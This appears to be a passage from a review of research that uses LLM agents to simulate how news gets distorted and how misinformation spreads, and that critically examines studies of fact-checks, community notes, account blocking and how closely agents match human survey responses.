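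The average error exceeded 3 in 66 of the 210 chains, was between 1 and 3 in 97, and was 1 or less in 47. The young parent distorted the articles most, averaging 5.48 across all ten, followed by the conservative religious leader, the lifestyle influencer and the environmentalist. The politically neutral news agency distorted them least, followed by the technology expert, the investigative journalist and the medical expert. In many of the worst chains, the index started low, jumped between about the fifth and ninth rewrites, and stayed high.

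Much of this ranking comes from the wording of the prompts. The young parent's prompt tells the agent to "remove or downplay anything that could be considered inappropriate or harmful", and each fact it removes can add a point to its error. The religious leader's prompt has a similar instruction about content that contradicts the leader's beliefs. The agent told to stir up conflict distorted the news much less than the young parent, probably because an agent can exaggerate a dispute without leaving out facts. Another prompt allows an agent with little technical knowledge to distort the original meaning slightly, yet that agent's average error was below 2. The experiment shows which instructions make GPT-4o drop facts, but it can't show that real parents distort the news more than real troublemakers do.

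The article on crime statistics was the most distorted, with an average error of 4.2 across all personas. An article about students at a robotics competition was the least distorted, with an average below 1. Maurya and colleagues suggest that alarming and emotional subjects encourage distortion. But topic alone cannot explain the differences, because the robotics story was one of three articles on education, and another of these, about the use of AI in college debating, was among the five most distorted.

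Some of the differences may come from the questions. Four of the ten questions on an article about a tennis tournament ask what might happen next, including whether rumours about changes to the ranking system might arise, and the article does not contain the answers. Two questions about the crime article ask whether hate crime rose and whether police work alone explains the fall in crime, and the article supports neither claim. The paper sets all ten reference answers to 1, and the auditor's prompt uses 1 for yes. If the software followed both rules literally, an exact copy of the crime article would be marked wrong on both questions. That could help explain why every persona, including the neutral news agency, averaged more than 1 on this article.

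### Chains of mixed personas

In a second experiment, Maurya and colleagues randomly assigned personas to the 30 positions in each chain, using each persona at most twice. The average error exceeded 3 in 179 of 210 cases (85 per cent), compared with 31 per cent when all the agents in a chain shared a persona. For seven of the ten articles, it exceeded 3 in every chain. The researchers conclude that interaction between different personas quickly makes early distortions worse.

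A similar result would appear even if interaction had no special effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the personas are careful and keep a given fact with probability 0.99 at each rewrite, the other half are careless and keep it with probability 0.8, and a lost fact never returns. If each persona has its own chain of 30 rewrites, the fact survives in 74 per cent of the careful chains (0.99³⁰) and 0.1 per cent of the careless ones (0.8³⁰), an average of 37 per cent. In a mixed chain with 15 agents of each kind, it survives with probability 0.99¹⁵ × 0.8¹⁵, or 3 per cent. Mixing lowers the average because it puts careless agents in nearly every chain instead of only their own.

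In some mixed chains on crime and healthcare, the error index rose as high as 5 and later fell back to 1 or 0. An agent that sees only the previous version can restore a missing fact only by guessing, so some of these drops probably reflect inconsistent answers from the auditor.

### True news that turns false in a network

Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Stepwise Deception*, replaced the chain with a network of 40 GPT-4o-mini agents. All 40 start with the same true story, so the experiment measures distortion rather than spread. On each of 30 simulated days, an agent reads its neighbours' versions, updates its memory and writes a new version. Unlike an agent in a telephone chain, it can also draw on its own previous version.

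Each agent has a personality and one of four roles. Spreaders share the story quickly without checking it. Commentators modify it or add their views, verifiers do some checking before they share it, and bystanders read it but don't spread it.

GPT-4o-mini also measures the distortion. It compares each version with the original and scores six kinds of change from 1 to 10: sentiment, new information, certainty, style, references to time, and perspective. The deviation score is the average of the six. Three doctoral students scored a sample of 50 news items by the same criteria. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.71 with the model's, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the model judges change roughly as these readers do. However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a story is false, since an accurate story rewritten as an indignant opinion piece would score high on sentiment,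 style and perspective.

| What the researchers varied | Average deviation score on the last day |
|---|---|
| Topic | politics 6.59; science 3.47 |
| Network | tightly clustered 6.66; scale-free 4.96; random 4.21 |
| Way of spreading | through highly connected agents 5.07; emotional language 4.30; normal 3.52 |
| Personality | impressionable 5.68; vigilant 4.59 |

The political story was about Argentina's 2023 debt agreement with the International Monetary Fund, and the science story was about gene editing. Almost half of the final gap was already there on the first day, when politics scored 3.44 and science 2.03. This part of the gap comes from how the agents first rewrote each story, not from repeated retelling. With only one story per topic, the gap could also come from the particular stories, although the paper reports consistent results from a set of 120 stories across five topics.

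The comparison with real data only partly supports the paper's claim that the simulation "accurately reproduces known fake news". Liu, Song and colleagues point out that their results agree with earlier research, in which political falsehoods and clustered networks also stood out. They also report that the simulation recovered 73 per cent of fake news on each topic, but give little detail of how they chose the real stories or judged a match. In their main example, a true report of the attack on Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania turned into the claim that nobody had attacked him and the event was staged. Similar claims circulated on Twitter. But 40 agents produce 1,200 versions of a story in 30 days, and some may resemble a real falsehood by chance. A fair test would also count the falsehoods the agents invented that never appeared in real life. The researchers say that no comprehensive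 dataset yet follows true stories as they become false.

When the four roles were removed from the simulation, distortion no longer built up from day to day. Removing only the commentators reduced distortion more than removing any other single role, while removing the verifiers increased it. The distortion was therefore largely an artefact of prompts that tell agents to modify the news or add opinions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which audits published simulations and also reproduces a 15-agent telephone game, includes *The Stepwise Deception* in its audit.

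### Distortion without personas

Removing the roles stopped the build-up in that network, but in other experiments models lost facts even without being told to take sides. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 100 BuzzFeed articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions and answers for each article, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article repeatedly in different styles, such as "Strictly Factual" or a style for teenagers. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers.

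Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers per rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so this rate is weak evidence about current ones. Some of the errors may also have come from the model that answered the questions, since it missed about 4 per cent before the first rewrite. No prompt asked for false information, but a version for teenagers may leave out details on purpose.

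In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) removed that ambiguity by instructing models to preserve the full meaning. The models translated short English texts into another language and back, 100 times. One news report began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was about a bus fined $50,000. After 100, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

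To measure the loss, a judge model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) splits each new version into individual facts and checks how many of them the original supports. The score falls when a retelling adds invented facts, but not when it leaves facts out. Maurya and colleagues' questions do detect omissions, though they can miss inventions. In the nasal spray example, the first two retellings would get full marks and only the third would score lower. Using both measures would help distinguish stories that have only been shortened from those that have become false.

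With Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, news articles lost accuracy about 4.5 times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. Among the chains that used more than one other language, accuracy fell fastest when each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English. After ten such rounds, or 50 translations, the original article supported only about 5 per cent of the facts in the resulting text.

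Rephrasing in English, which is closer to what agents do on a social network, also caused a steady loss of facts over 100 rounds. The loss was faster when Llama and a second small model, Mistral, took turns than when either worked alone, and fastest when a third model, Gemma, joined them. Mixing models had mixed results in translation. Through Thai, the pair did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone, and adding Gemma to a chain through French and Thai slowed the loss.

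Much of the distortion also depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. When Llama translated through French at a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. A prompt that forbade the model to add, omit or modify any detail also preserved more of the facts. A study of how personas distort news therefore needs a control chain with the same model and temperature but a plain instruction to pass the story on. Only the difference between the persona chain and the control chain is evidence of the persona's effect.

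## Tests of fact-checks, labels and account blocking

A platform can respond to a false claim by labelling it, letting users attach a correction, deleting it, showing it to fewer people or blocking the accounts that share it. In a simulation, researchers can test each response on the same platform. The comparison is fair if they otherwise keep the agents, posts and prompts the same and repeat each run.

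### Four kinds of moderation in MOSAIC

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares a simulated platform without fact-checking to versions with notes written by users, an outside fact-checker, or both. Each simulation starts with 50 agents in a scale-free network and lasts 40 steps. The program adds news posts to the agents' feeds, about one in ten of them false, and the agents can like, share, comment on or ignore each post. The false posts come from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists track false news stories, and the true ones from major news outlets.

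In the version with notes, modelled on X's Community Notes, agents can also attach notes to posts and rate other agents' notes as helpful or unhelpful. The outside fact-checker is a separate language model that normally reviews five posts per step, giving priority to popular and flagged ones. It returns a verdict of true, false or unverified, with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The platform deletes a post if it is rated false with a confidence of at least 0.9. When notes and the fact-checker are used together, this threshold drops to 0.7 for posts that have a note.

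Vosoughi and colleagues found that false claims spread further than true ones on Twitter, but false claims did not spread further in the MOSAIC simulation. With GPT-4o agents and no moderation, 450 true posts received 84 shares (0.19 per post) and 50 false posts received 2 (0.04 per post). Liu and colleagues suggest that agents may pass over claims they are unsure about, which are more often false, and that safety training may make commercial models less likely to share doubtful content.

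The experiment doesn't test either explanation, and the choice of posts suggests a third. The team favoured popular non-political articles when collecting true ones, but describes the false posts as political misinformation, so the agents may have avoided politics rather than falsehood. A fairer test would use true and false stories on the same subjects. The agents' own explanations would not show which account is right. In a separate run, 13.5 per cent of the reasons agents gave for flagging a post were positive in tone, although flagging is a complaint.

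### Engagement per post

Conditions had between 368 and 500 posts, so the published totals are easier to compare per post. The table adds up likes, comments and shares. The outside checker here reviews five posts per step and has no web access.

| Interactions per post | GPT-4o: true | GPT-4o: false | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: true | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: false | DeepSeek-V3: true | DeepSeek-V3: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
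| No moderation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Community notes | 2.6 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Outside checker | 17.1 | 8.3 | 40.7 | 9.7 | 38.3 | 17.5 |
| Both | 15.8 | 5.0 | 43.1 | 0.3 | 35.4 | 9.4 |

All three forms of moderation that Liu and colleagues tested increased engagement with true news for all three models. Community notes reduced engagement with false posts for Claude and DeepSeek but not for GPT-4o, the combined system reduced it only for Claude, and the outside checker increased it for all three. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all three forms suppress misinformation.

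Shares matter most for spread, and with GPT-4o they followed the same pattern. Under the outside checker, shares per false post rose from 0.04 to 0.69 (31 shares on 45 posts), while shares per true post rose from 0.19 to 1.86 (752 on 405). False posts therefore went from about a fifth as many shares per post as true ones to more than a third, although the starting figure is based on only two shares of false posts. DeepSeek agents never shared a false post in any condition. Most of the additional interactions with false posts were comments, some of which may have disputed the claim, so the interaction totals may overstate support for it.

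### Why engagement rose

Deleting false posts cannot explain the increase. With Claude, the checker had a recall of zero, meaning it identified none of the false posts, yet interactions rose about 14-fold per true post and about 11-fold per false post.

The prompts are a more likely cause, because they differed between conditions. Without moderation, agents are told to interact according to their interests and beliefs, and are encouraged to share information that seems "surprising or novel". The printed prompt for the outside-checker condition has neither instruction and only lists the possible actions. Agents that aren't told to consider their interests may react to much more of their feed. The paper also states that agents are told to watch for falsehoods when fact-checking is on, but the printed prompt for the outside-checker condition has no such warning. A warning should in any case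 make agents more cautious about false posts, not less.

The checker's verdicts may also have reassured agents. Liu and colleagues suspect that agents engage less with posts when they are unsure whether they are true, and a visible verdict of "true" would remove that doubt. This could explain some of the engagement with true posts, but it would explain the rise for false posts only if the checker wrongly marked many of them as true. Popularity could have amplified any of these effects, since agents see how many likes, comments and shares a post already has.

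Chance is hard to rule out because the paper does not report the number of runs behind each row of results or the range across runs. The population size is also uncertain, because the main text describes up to two new agents joining at every step, which could take the total from 50 to 130, while an appendix says that none join. A larger population would increase engagement, but not 14-fold. The project's fees for commercial models were about $940, so repeating the runs would probably have been affordable. A useful control would keep the prompt for the outside checker but hide its verdicts and delete nothing.

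The timing of interactions also gives reason to doubt that the outside checker was simply beneficial. When it was used, false posts at first drew more interactions than true ones with all three models, and true posts overtook them later. With Claude, this happened even though the checker caught nothing.

One comparison in the paper avoids the problem of different prompts. For GPT-4o, the outside checker had access to web search and reviewed either five or ten posts per step. When it reviewed ten instead of five, interactions per false post fell from 10.2 to 5.0, while interactions per true post stayed at 14 to 15. This is the best evidence in the study that more checking reduces engagement with false posts. However, shares of false posts rose from 20 to 27, and each figure may come from a single run.

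### How well the checkers caught false posts

Liu and colleagues also score each system by its precision, the fraction of posts it marks as false that really are false, and its recall, the fraction of false posts it catches. They judge the combined system best; with Claude, it had a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 81 per cent. GPT-4o's outside checker, without web access, had a precision of only 22 per cent.

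The recall figures for the different systems do not appear to measure the same thing. With web search and ten reviews per step, the outside checker has a reported recall of 90 per cent. That run had 42 false posts, and 90 per cent of 42 is 37.8, which is not a whole number. The scores do fit 18 correct detections out of 20, so the calculation probably counts only false posts that the checker reviewed. The 100 per cent recall reported for five reviews per step probably has the same limit, since five reviews per step over 40 steps cover at most 200 of the 420 posts. The figures for community notes fit the full set of false posts (22 of 49 with GPT-4o). A false post that is never reviewed therefore lowers the recall reported for community notes, but probably not the recall reported for the outside checker.

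### The comparison with 204 people

To show that the agents behave realistically, Liu and colleagues recruited 204 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They built an agent to match each person, using survey answers about background, values and habits. People and agents then reacted to the same two feeds, containing 30 posts, a tenth of them false.

| Difference per post | Size | p-value |
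|---|---|---|
| Likes | people gave 2.17 more | 0.19 |
| Comments | agents wrote 1.87 more | 0.30 |
| Shares | people made 0.80 more | 0.04 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, a difference is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and the team treats the p-values for likes and comments as evidence that agents closely mirror people. But a high p-value only means that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may be equally compatible with a large one. The test statistic t is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference. For likes, t is 1.33, so the standard error is 2.17/1.33 = 1.63. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about one like fewer per post to more than five likes more. To show that people and agents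 are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could tolerate and show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

Sharing did differ significantly. The gap was 0.80 shares among 204 viewers, or 0.4 percentage points. The proportion of followers who retweet a post on Twitter is also well below 1 per cent, so even a gap this small could change how far a claim spreads.

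The comparison also cannot confirm that people would favour true posts as the agents did, because it included very few false posts and the published results combine them with the true ones. It did not test interaction within a network. It did not test moderation either, because nobody saw a note or a verdict.

The team also compared people and agents within 52 demographic groups and found a significant difference in at least one kind of reaction for 14 of them. With three independent tests per group, chance alone would produce about seven such groups. We can't conclude that agents matched people in the other 38, because a test on a small group can miss a large difference.

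In a run with 161 agents and 4,249 posts, Liu and colleagues also found that a few users attracted most of the engagement, as on real platforms. Among the 50 most popular users, popularity fell roughly in proportion to rank^−0.6. They describe this exponent as lower than the 1.5 to 2.5 usually found on real networks, but the two may be different quantities. If popularity falls as rank^−a, the number of users with popularity x falls as x^−(1 + 1/a). For a = 0.6, that exponent is 2.7, slightly above the usual range. The resemblance is still weak evidence about LLM agents, because the simulated feed favours accounts that a user already follows, and this alone could make popular accounts more popular.

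### Agents as the fact-checking crowd

Simulated community notes also depend on how agents judge claims. Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* by rerunning an earlier experiment with agents in place of the human volunteers. They gave 50 agents personas based on those volunteers, including age, education, party and views on climate policy. Ten agents judged each of 70 political and social statements from 2022. For each statement, an agent chose one web page as evidence, read a summary of it and filled in a questionnaire. The researchers compared the agents' average verdict with that of expert fact-checkers.

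| Crowd | Correct out of 70, true or false | Correct out of 70, six-level scale | Agreement within the crowd (true or false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 41 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 33 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 30 | 0.85 |
| People | 62 | 33 | 0.15 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Costabile and colleagues conclude that agent crowds outperform human ones. On the simple choice between true and false, only Llama was clearly ahead, and its lead of five statements could be chance. Even if the human crowd also got wrong every statement that Llama did, which is the most favourable case for Llama, a standard paired test would give a p-value of 0.06.

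The agents also had help that the people did not. GPT-4o, a much larger model, was given the statement when it wrote the summaries, so it may account for some of the small models' success. All three small models also came out after 2022, and their training data may have included the statements and published verdicts on them. So the result doesn't show that the agents would do as well on a new rumour, which is when a platform most needs a correction.

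The high agreement among agents could make simulated crowds unrealistic. Individual people were right about 72 per cent of the time, but the average of ten was right 89 per cent of the time, because people make different mistakes that partly cancel out. Individual Llama agents were right 93 per cent of the time, and combining ten raised that only to 96 per cent. Ten copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their votes adds little information.

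The agents' accuracy did not differ significantly by their personas' party, age, gender, education or ethnicity, whereas the human volunteers' accuracy varied significantly with age and gender. Costabile and colleagues describe this as a failure to imitate human diversity but a possible strength for fact-checking. It is mainly a problem for simulating Community Notes, because X's system favours notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Earlier research they cite found that people scrutinise posts from political opponents more than posts from their own side. If all the simulated raters think alike, the simulation leaves out the main obstacle for a real note, which is getting approval from people who disagree with each other. In MOSAIC, a single helpful rating was enough for a note to count.

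Agents may also rate notes more harshly than people do. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Weibo Annotations, a Chinese system in which users submit corrections and the platform decides which to display. They had four language models and six experienced users rate notes on a scale from 1 to 5. All four models rated the notes lower than the users did. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, rated evidence 1.70 points lower on average and objectivity 1.64 points lower. The correlation between the models' ratings and the users' ratings was only 0.21 to 0.25. The models rated notes without personas, but the result suggests that researchers should compare simulated agents' ratings with human ratings before using them to decide which notes succeed.

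### Comments, accuracy labels and blocked accounts

MOSAIC used only one kind of network, while *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures* compares interventions in random, scale-free and high-brokerage networks. In the high-brokerage network, a few agents connect clusters that would otherwise be separate. The networks have 288 or 300 agents and about 12 links per agent, which avoids a problem in Hu and colleagues' comparison, where the number of friends varied along with the network structure. The simulation begins with the best-connected agent, lasts seven days, and uses GPT-3.5 and five false political stories.

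Without any intervention, the stories spread fastest in the scale-free network and slowest in the high-brokerage one, where they spread quickly within clusters but less easily between them. Agents high in extraversion or openness shared more than agents low in those traits. The paper presents this as support for the simulation, because research on people has found the same. However, the effect of extraversion is largely an artefact of the prompt, which defines high extraversion as "sociable" and low extraversion as "social withdrawal", and then asks whether the agent would share the story with friends "based on your personality".

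The researchers tested three interventions:

- Every agent that shares the story has to add a comment with its opinion, including whether it believes the story.
- Once 10 per cent of agents have received the story, the platform tells recipients that it is false.
- Once 10 per cent have received it, the platform blocks highly connected agents that score high in openness or extraversion, using a cut-off of the top 20 per cent.

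Comments made no significant difference in any network. The researchers had hoped that writing a comment would make agents think more critically, but some agents shared a story to ask their friends whether it was true. This still exposed new readers to the claim, and the researchers counted it as spread, although a doubtful comment may have left those readers less convinced than the story alone would have.

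Blocking accounts significantly reduced sharing in all three networks. The accuracy label reduced sharing in the random and high-brokerage networks but not in the scale-free network, although the paper's conclusion describes both measures as particularly effective there. The label reduced the number of agents the story reached in every network, but blocking reduced it more in the scale-free network.

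The reproduction number suggests why the network matters. Imagine two networks of 100 accounts with an average of 12 links each. In the even network, every account has 12 links. In the other, 90 accounts have 6 and 10 hubs have 66. A claim that travels along a random link is more likely to arrive at a hub, because hubs have more links. From there it can travel on along every link except the one it came by. If k is the number of links an account has, the average number of onward links is

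Σ k(k − 1) / Σ k

with both sums taken over all accounts. The result is 11 for the even network and 38 for the network with hubs. If each contact reshares with probability 0.2, R is 2.2 in one and 7.6 in the other.

| Invented example | R, even network | R, network with hubs |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| Ten accounts blocked (the hubs, if there are any) | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| Label that cuts resharing by 70% | 0.66 | 2.3 |

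Blocking the hubs stops the claim because more than half of all link ends belong to them. The label lowers the probability of resharing equally for everyone, which is enough to stop the claim in the even network but not in the one with hubs. Timing may add to the difference, because the best-connected agent in a scale-free network can reach more than 10 per cent of the population with its first share, before either measure begins.

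The label may also have failed in the scale-free network by chance. The paper describes only five stories, and the researchers discarded runs in which the first agent did not share the story. A test with so few runs can easily miss a real effect.

The comparison also leaves out the downside of blocking. The simulated platform blocks agents because of their connections and personality, including some that have not yet seen the story. The experiment includes no true news, so it can't measure how much accurate information those agents would have passed on. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* found that true evidence also spreads better from central agents, so blocking them could stop a lot of it.

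### Which rankings have been checked in the field

MOSAIC and the three-network study both rank interventions, but neither compares its ranking with a field experiment. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, made this comparison for one of their three interventions, which aimed to increase engagement with verified news rather than limit false claims. They used the OASIS simulator with 13,835 GPT-4o-mini agents, each of which read 20 feeds of 40 real tweets. Some agents saw unmodified feeds. For others, the program replaced two or four tweets with news posts, displayed two news posts under a celebrity's name, or moved two news posts to the first and third positions.

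| Change to the feed | News engagements per agent per step | News as a share of all engagement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Two added, under a celebrity's name | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added, at the top | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Moving news to the top had by far the largest effect, but this may be due more to how a language model reads a prompt than to the news itself. The agents receive the whole feed as one text, and in the unmodified feeds 70 per cent of their engagement went to the first three posts. If those three positions attract equal attention, any two posts placed there would receive about 47 per cent of all engagement. The news posts received 41 per cent. Li and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend a test that separates a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. People also pay more attention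 to the top of a feed, but they scroll, and their preference for the top may be quite different in size from the agents'.

The field comparison covers only the addition of news posts. In an experiment on YouTube, researchers changed people's recommendations, which raised the share of news in what they saw by 12.0 percentage points. The share of news in what they watched rose by 16.3 points, or 1.36 points for each point of extra exposure. For the agents, the same ratio was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

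At most, this agreement supports the prediction that adding news increases engagement with news. An agent that chose posts at random would score 1, because the share of news in its engagement would rise as fast as the share of news in its feed. The result for four posts is closer to 1 than to the human figure. The two studies also measured different behavior: people on YouTube watched videos, while the agents liked, shared and commented on posts or followed accounts. Li and colleagues did not check whether moving posts to the top works better than adding more of them, and they know of no directly comparable human study of moving posts to the top or of the celebrity names.

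Fan and colleagues also tested language models' predictions against three years of activity on Weibo Annotations, including 42,853 notes. They identified five changes in the platform's rules, such as introducing payments for approved notes. They asked the models whether four measures of activity, including the numbers of notes submitted and displayed, would rise, fall or stay about the same after each change. GPT-6 Astra answered 67 per cent of the 40 questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for human forecasters and 39 to 53 per cent for three other models. Always answering "rise" would have scored 40 per cent. The questions cover only five changes, so they amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests.

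The team then tried to predict activity day by day with an agent-based model. Its agents followed fixed rules, and language models only proposed the settings, which the researchers adjusted to fit the first days after each change. The predictions barely followed the real rises and falls in activity, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. This shows that a model can predict the direction of a change fairly well and still be of little use for predicting its timing. The result does not count against simulations like MOSAIC, which use LLM agents.

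Fan and colleagues cite research on X in which community notes reduced the spread of misleading posts, but their late display limited the benefit. On Weibo, Fan and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between a note's quality and the engagement it received. A simulation of community notes would therefore need realistic delays and differences in visibility, as well as agents that can recognise a good note.

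## Single agents compared with people in surveys and experiments

Every simulation described so far relies on each agent reacting to a claim roughly as a person would. The MOSAIC team compared its agents with 204 people, but the comparison was too imprecise to show that agents and people react alike. Other researchers have tested agents one at a time. They give a model a description of a real person, ask it the questions that person answered, and compare the answers.

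In these tests, models often come fairly close to people's average level of belief in a claim, but they are poor at predicting which people believe it. They exaggerate how closely people's beliefs follow their attitudes, how closely sharing follows belief, and how readily people move towards others' opinions. People find a claim more credible if they have seen it before, but only some models show this effect.

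### Belief and sharing in three surveys

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used three surveys in which people judged false claims. An American health survey included the claims that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals and that a copper bracelet can treat diabetes. An American climate survey used memes, including one with the claim that a single eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity. The third survey, from South Korea in 2020, covered claims about the government's handling of the pandemic.

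Respondents rated how much they believed each claim and how willing they were to share it. They also reported their age, education, politics and media habits, and described the people they talk to, including how many of those people know each other. The researchers put these details into a prompt and told the model to answer as that respondent. They asked about belief and sharing in separate prompts so that one answer could not influence the other. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

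The table shows the rank correlation between belief and sharing, which is 1 if respondents rank in the same order by belief in the claims as by willingness to share them. The ranges cover three versions of the prompt.

| Survey | Respondents | Correlation in people | Correlation in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, US, 2023 | 486 | 0.606 | 0.898–0.930 |
| Climate, US, 2025 | 377 | 0.418 | 0.953–0.957 |
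| Pandemic politics, South Korea, 2020 | 708 | 0.342 | 0.742–0.773 |

People share things for reasons that have little to do with belief, such as amusement or showing which side they are on. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people shared 16 per cent of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. In the climate survey, respondents agreed with half of the memes on average but were willing to share less than a quarter. The models answered both questions using only the profile, which may be why their two answers were so similar.

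The models' answers were also much easier to predict from the profiles. The researchers fitted a linear regression to part of each dataset and measured how much of the variation in the remaining answers it explained.

| Variation explained by the profile | Belief: people | Belief: models | Sharing: people | Sharing: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 7% | 69–83% | 19% | 81–87% |
| Climate | 10% | 72–76% | 21% | 73–75% |
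| Pandemic politics | 23% | 74–75% | 4% | 58–70% |

Agents with the same profile usually agree about a claim, even though people who share a profile often disagree, so a simulated population divides too neatly into believers and sceptics. This is partly due to the instruction in the prompt for the models to answer "Based ONLY on the profile".

The way the researchers combined the answers also inflates both sets of figures. Before calculating them, they averaged the answers from 13 model settings, which cancels out much of the random variation. Nobody averaged 13 answers from each person. Suppose the profile explains a fraction s of the variation in each setting's answers, in the same way every time, and the rest is independent noise. Averaging divides the variance of the noise by 13, so the profile then explains

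s / (s + (1 − s)/13)

of the variation. By this formula, the 83 per cent for belief in the health claims would correspond to only 27 per cent for a single setting. That is still well above the 7 per cent for people. But for belief in the Korean claims the result would be 18 per cent, less than the human 23 per cent, and for sharing the climate memes it would be 19 per cent, about the same as for people.

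This calculation probably overcorrects, because language models tend to make similar mistakes, so their errors are not independent. The exaggeration is therefore likely real but smaller than the tables suggest. Separate figures for each model would show how much smaller.

### Right on average, wrong about individuals

The distribution of answers was closer to the human one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' averaged answers would have to move by 0.06 to 0.15 on average to match it. For sharing alone, the distance was 0.06 to 0.09. That would be a reasonably close match in a survey, but in the earlier example of a spreading claim, a difference of two reshares per hundred views decided whether the claim died out.

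Survey respondents were willing to share 23 per cent of the climate memes, far more than people actually share on Twitter. Even an agent that copied the survey answers perfectly would therefore share much too often in a simulated feed.

The models did worse at predicting differences between individual respondents. The correlation between a respondent's belief and the average answer of the corresponding agents was 0.24 to 0.32 with the original prompt. For sharing, it was 0.28 in the health survey, 0.15 in the climate survey and 0.02 in the Korean survey. A simulation that depends on which accounts share a claim would therefore often select the wrong ones, for example when testing the effect of blocking the accounts most likely to share it.

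### The neglect of personal networks

Choi and colleagues also removed groups of details from the regression to see how much each contributed. In the human data, both attitudes and personal networks helped to predict belief and sharing. In the models' data, attitudes dominated, and removing the network details made little or no difference. Neither moving those details from the beginning of the prompt to the end nor replacing them with summary scores helped.

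The researchers looked for an explanation in about 42,600 passages of reasoning that models wrote with their answers. These passages mentioned political leaning and trust in science most often, and rarely mentioned the respondent's contacts. The researchers also searched the public training data of the Olmo models for text connecting misinformation with the details in the profiles. Of the 187 passages they found, many linked misinformation to trust in science, social media use or health literacy. Models may therefore repeat what is often written about people who believe false claims. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive. The search returned at most ten passages per query and covered the training data of only one family of models.

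A simpler reason may be that a profile entry such as trusting scientists "a lot" bears directly on a claim about vaccines, whereas to use the network details, a model has to combine facts about several people and work out what they imply for the respondent.

This result is fairly weak evidence against simulated networks. The models made little use of a description of someone's contacts, but agents in a simulation read posts from their contacts and may respond strongly to those. Among people, the whole profile explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in answers, and networks accounted for only part of that.

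### What changes if agents share only what they believe

When a simulation links belief and sharing too closely, it can give the wrong answer about a correction even if its initial sharing rate is right. Suppose that 20 accounts see each share and a fifth of them believe the claim. Among people, believers share it with probability 0.10 and everyone else with probability 0.05. The overall probability is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06, so R, the average number of new shares each share produces, is 1.2. In the simulation, only believers share, with probability 0.30, which gives the same overall probability and the same R. If a fact-check then halves the number of believers without changing how likely each group is to share, R falls to 1.1 among people and 0.6 in the simulation, so the simulation wrongly predicts that the claim will die out.

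| Invented example | R before the fact-check | R after it |
|---|---|---|
| People, some of whom share without believing | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Agents that share only what they believe | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The fact-check stops the claim in the simulation, but the claim can still spread among people, because two thirds of their original sharing came from those who did not believe it. Researchers could not detect this error from the initial figures, since both populations shared the claim at the same rate.

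The opposite error is also possible. A prompt that asks users to think before they share might work mainly on people who pass on things they doubt. If the simulation has no such users, the prompt will appear useless.

This example is an extreme case, because agents may still share some claims they doubt even when belief and sharing are highly correlated. But some experiments impose this extreme by design. Hu and colleagues, for example, required each agent's answer to agree with its post. Researchers who want to test corrections should check how often agents share claims they have just rated as false.

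### Seeing the same claim again

People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even without evidence for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and usually explain it by saying that familiar statements are easier to process. It matters for misinformation because a campaign can repeat a claim many times at little cost.

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3. They wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", and asked for ratings of truth, interest, importance and sentiment. In both groups, earlier exposure to a statement raised ratings of its truth but not the other ratings. A mere exposure effect, in which familiarity makes statements more attractive in general, should have raised the other ratings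 too.

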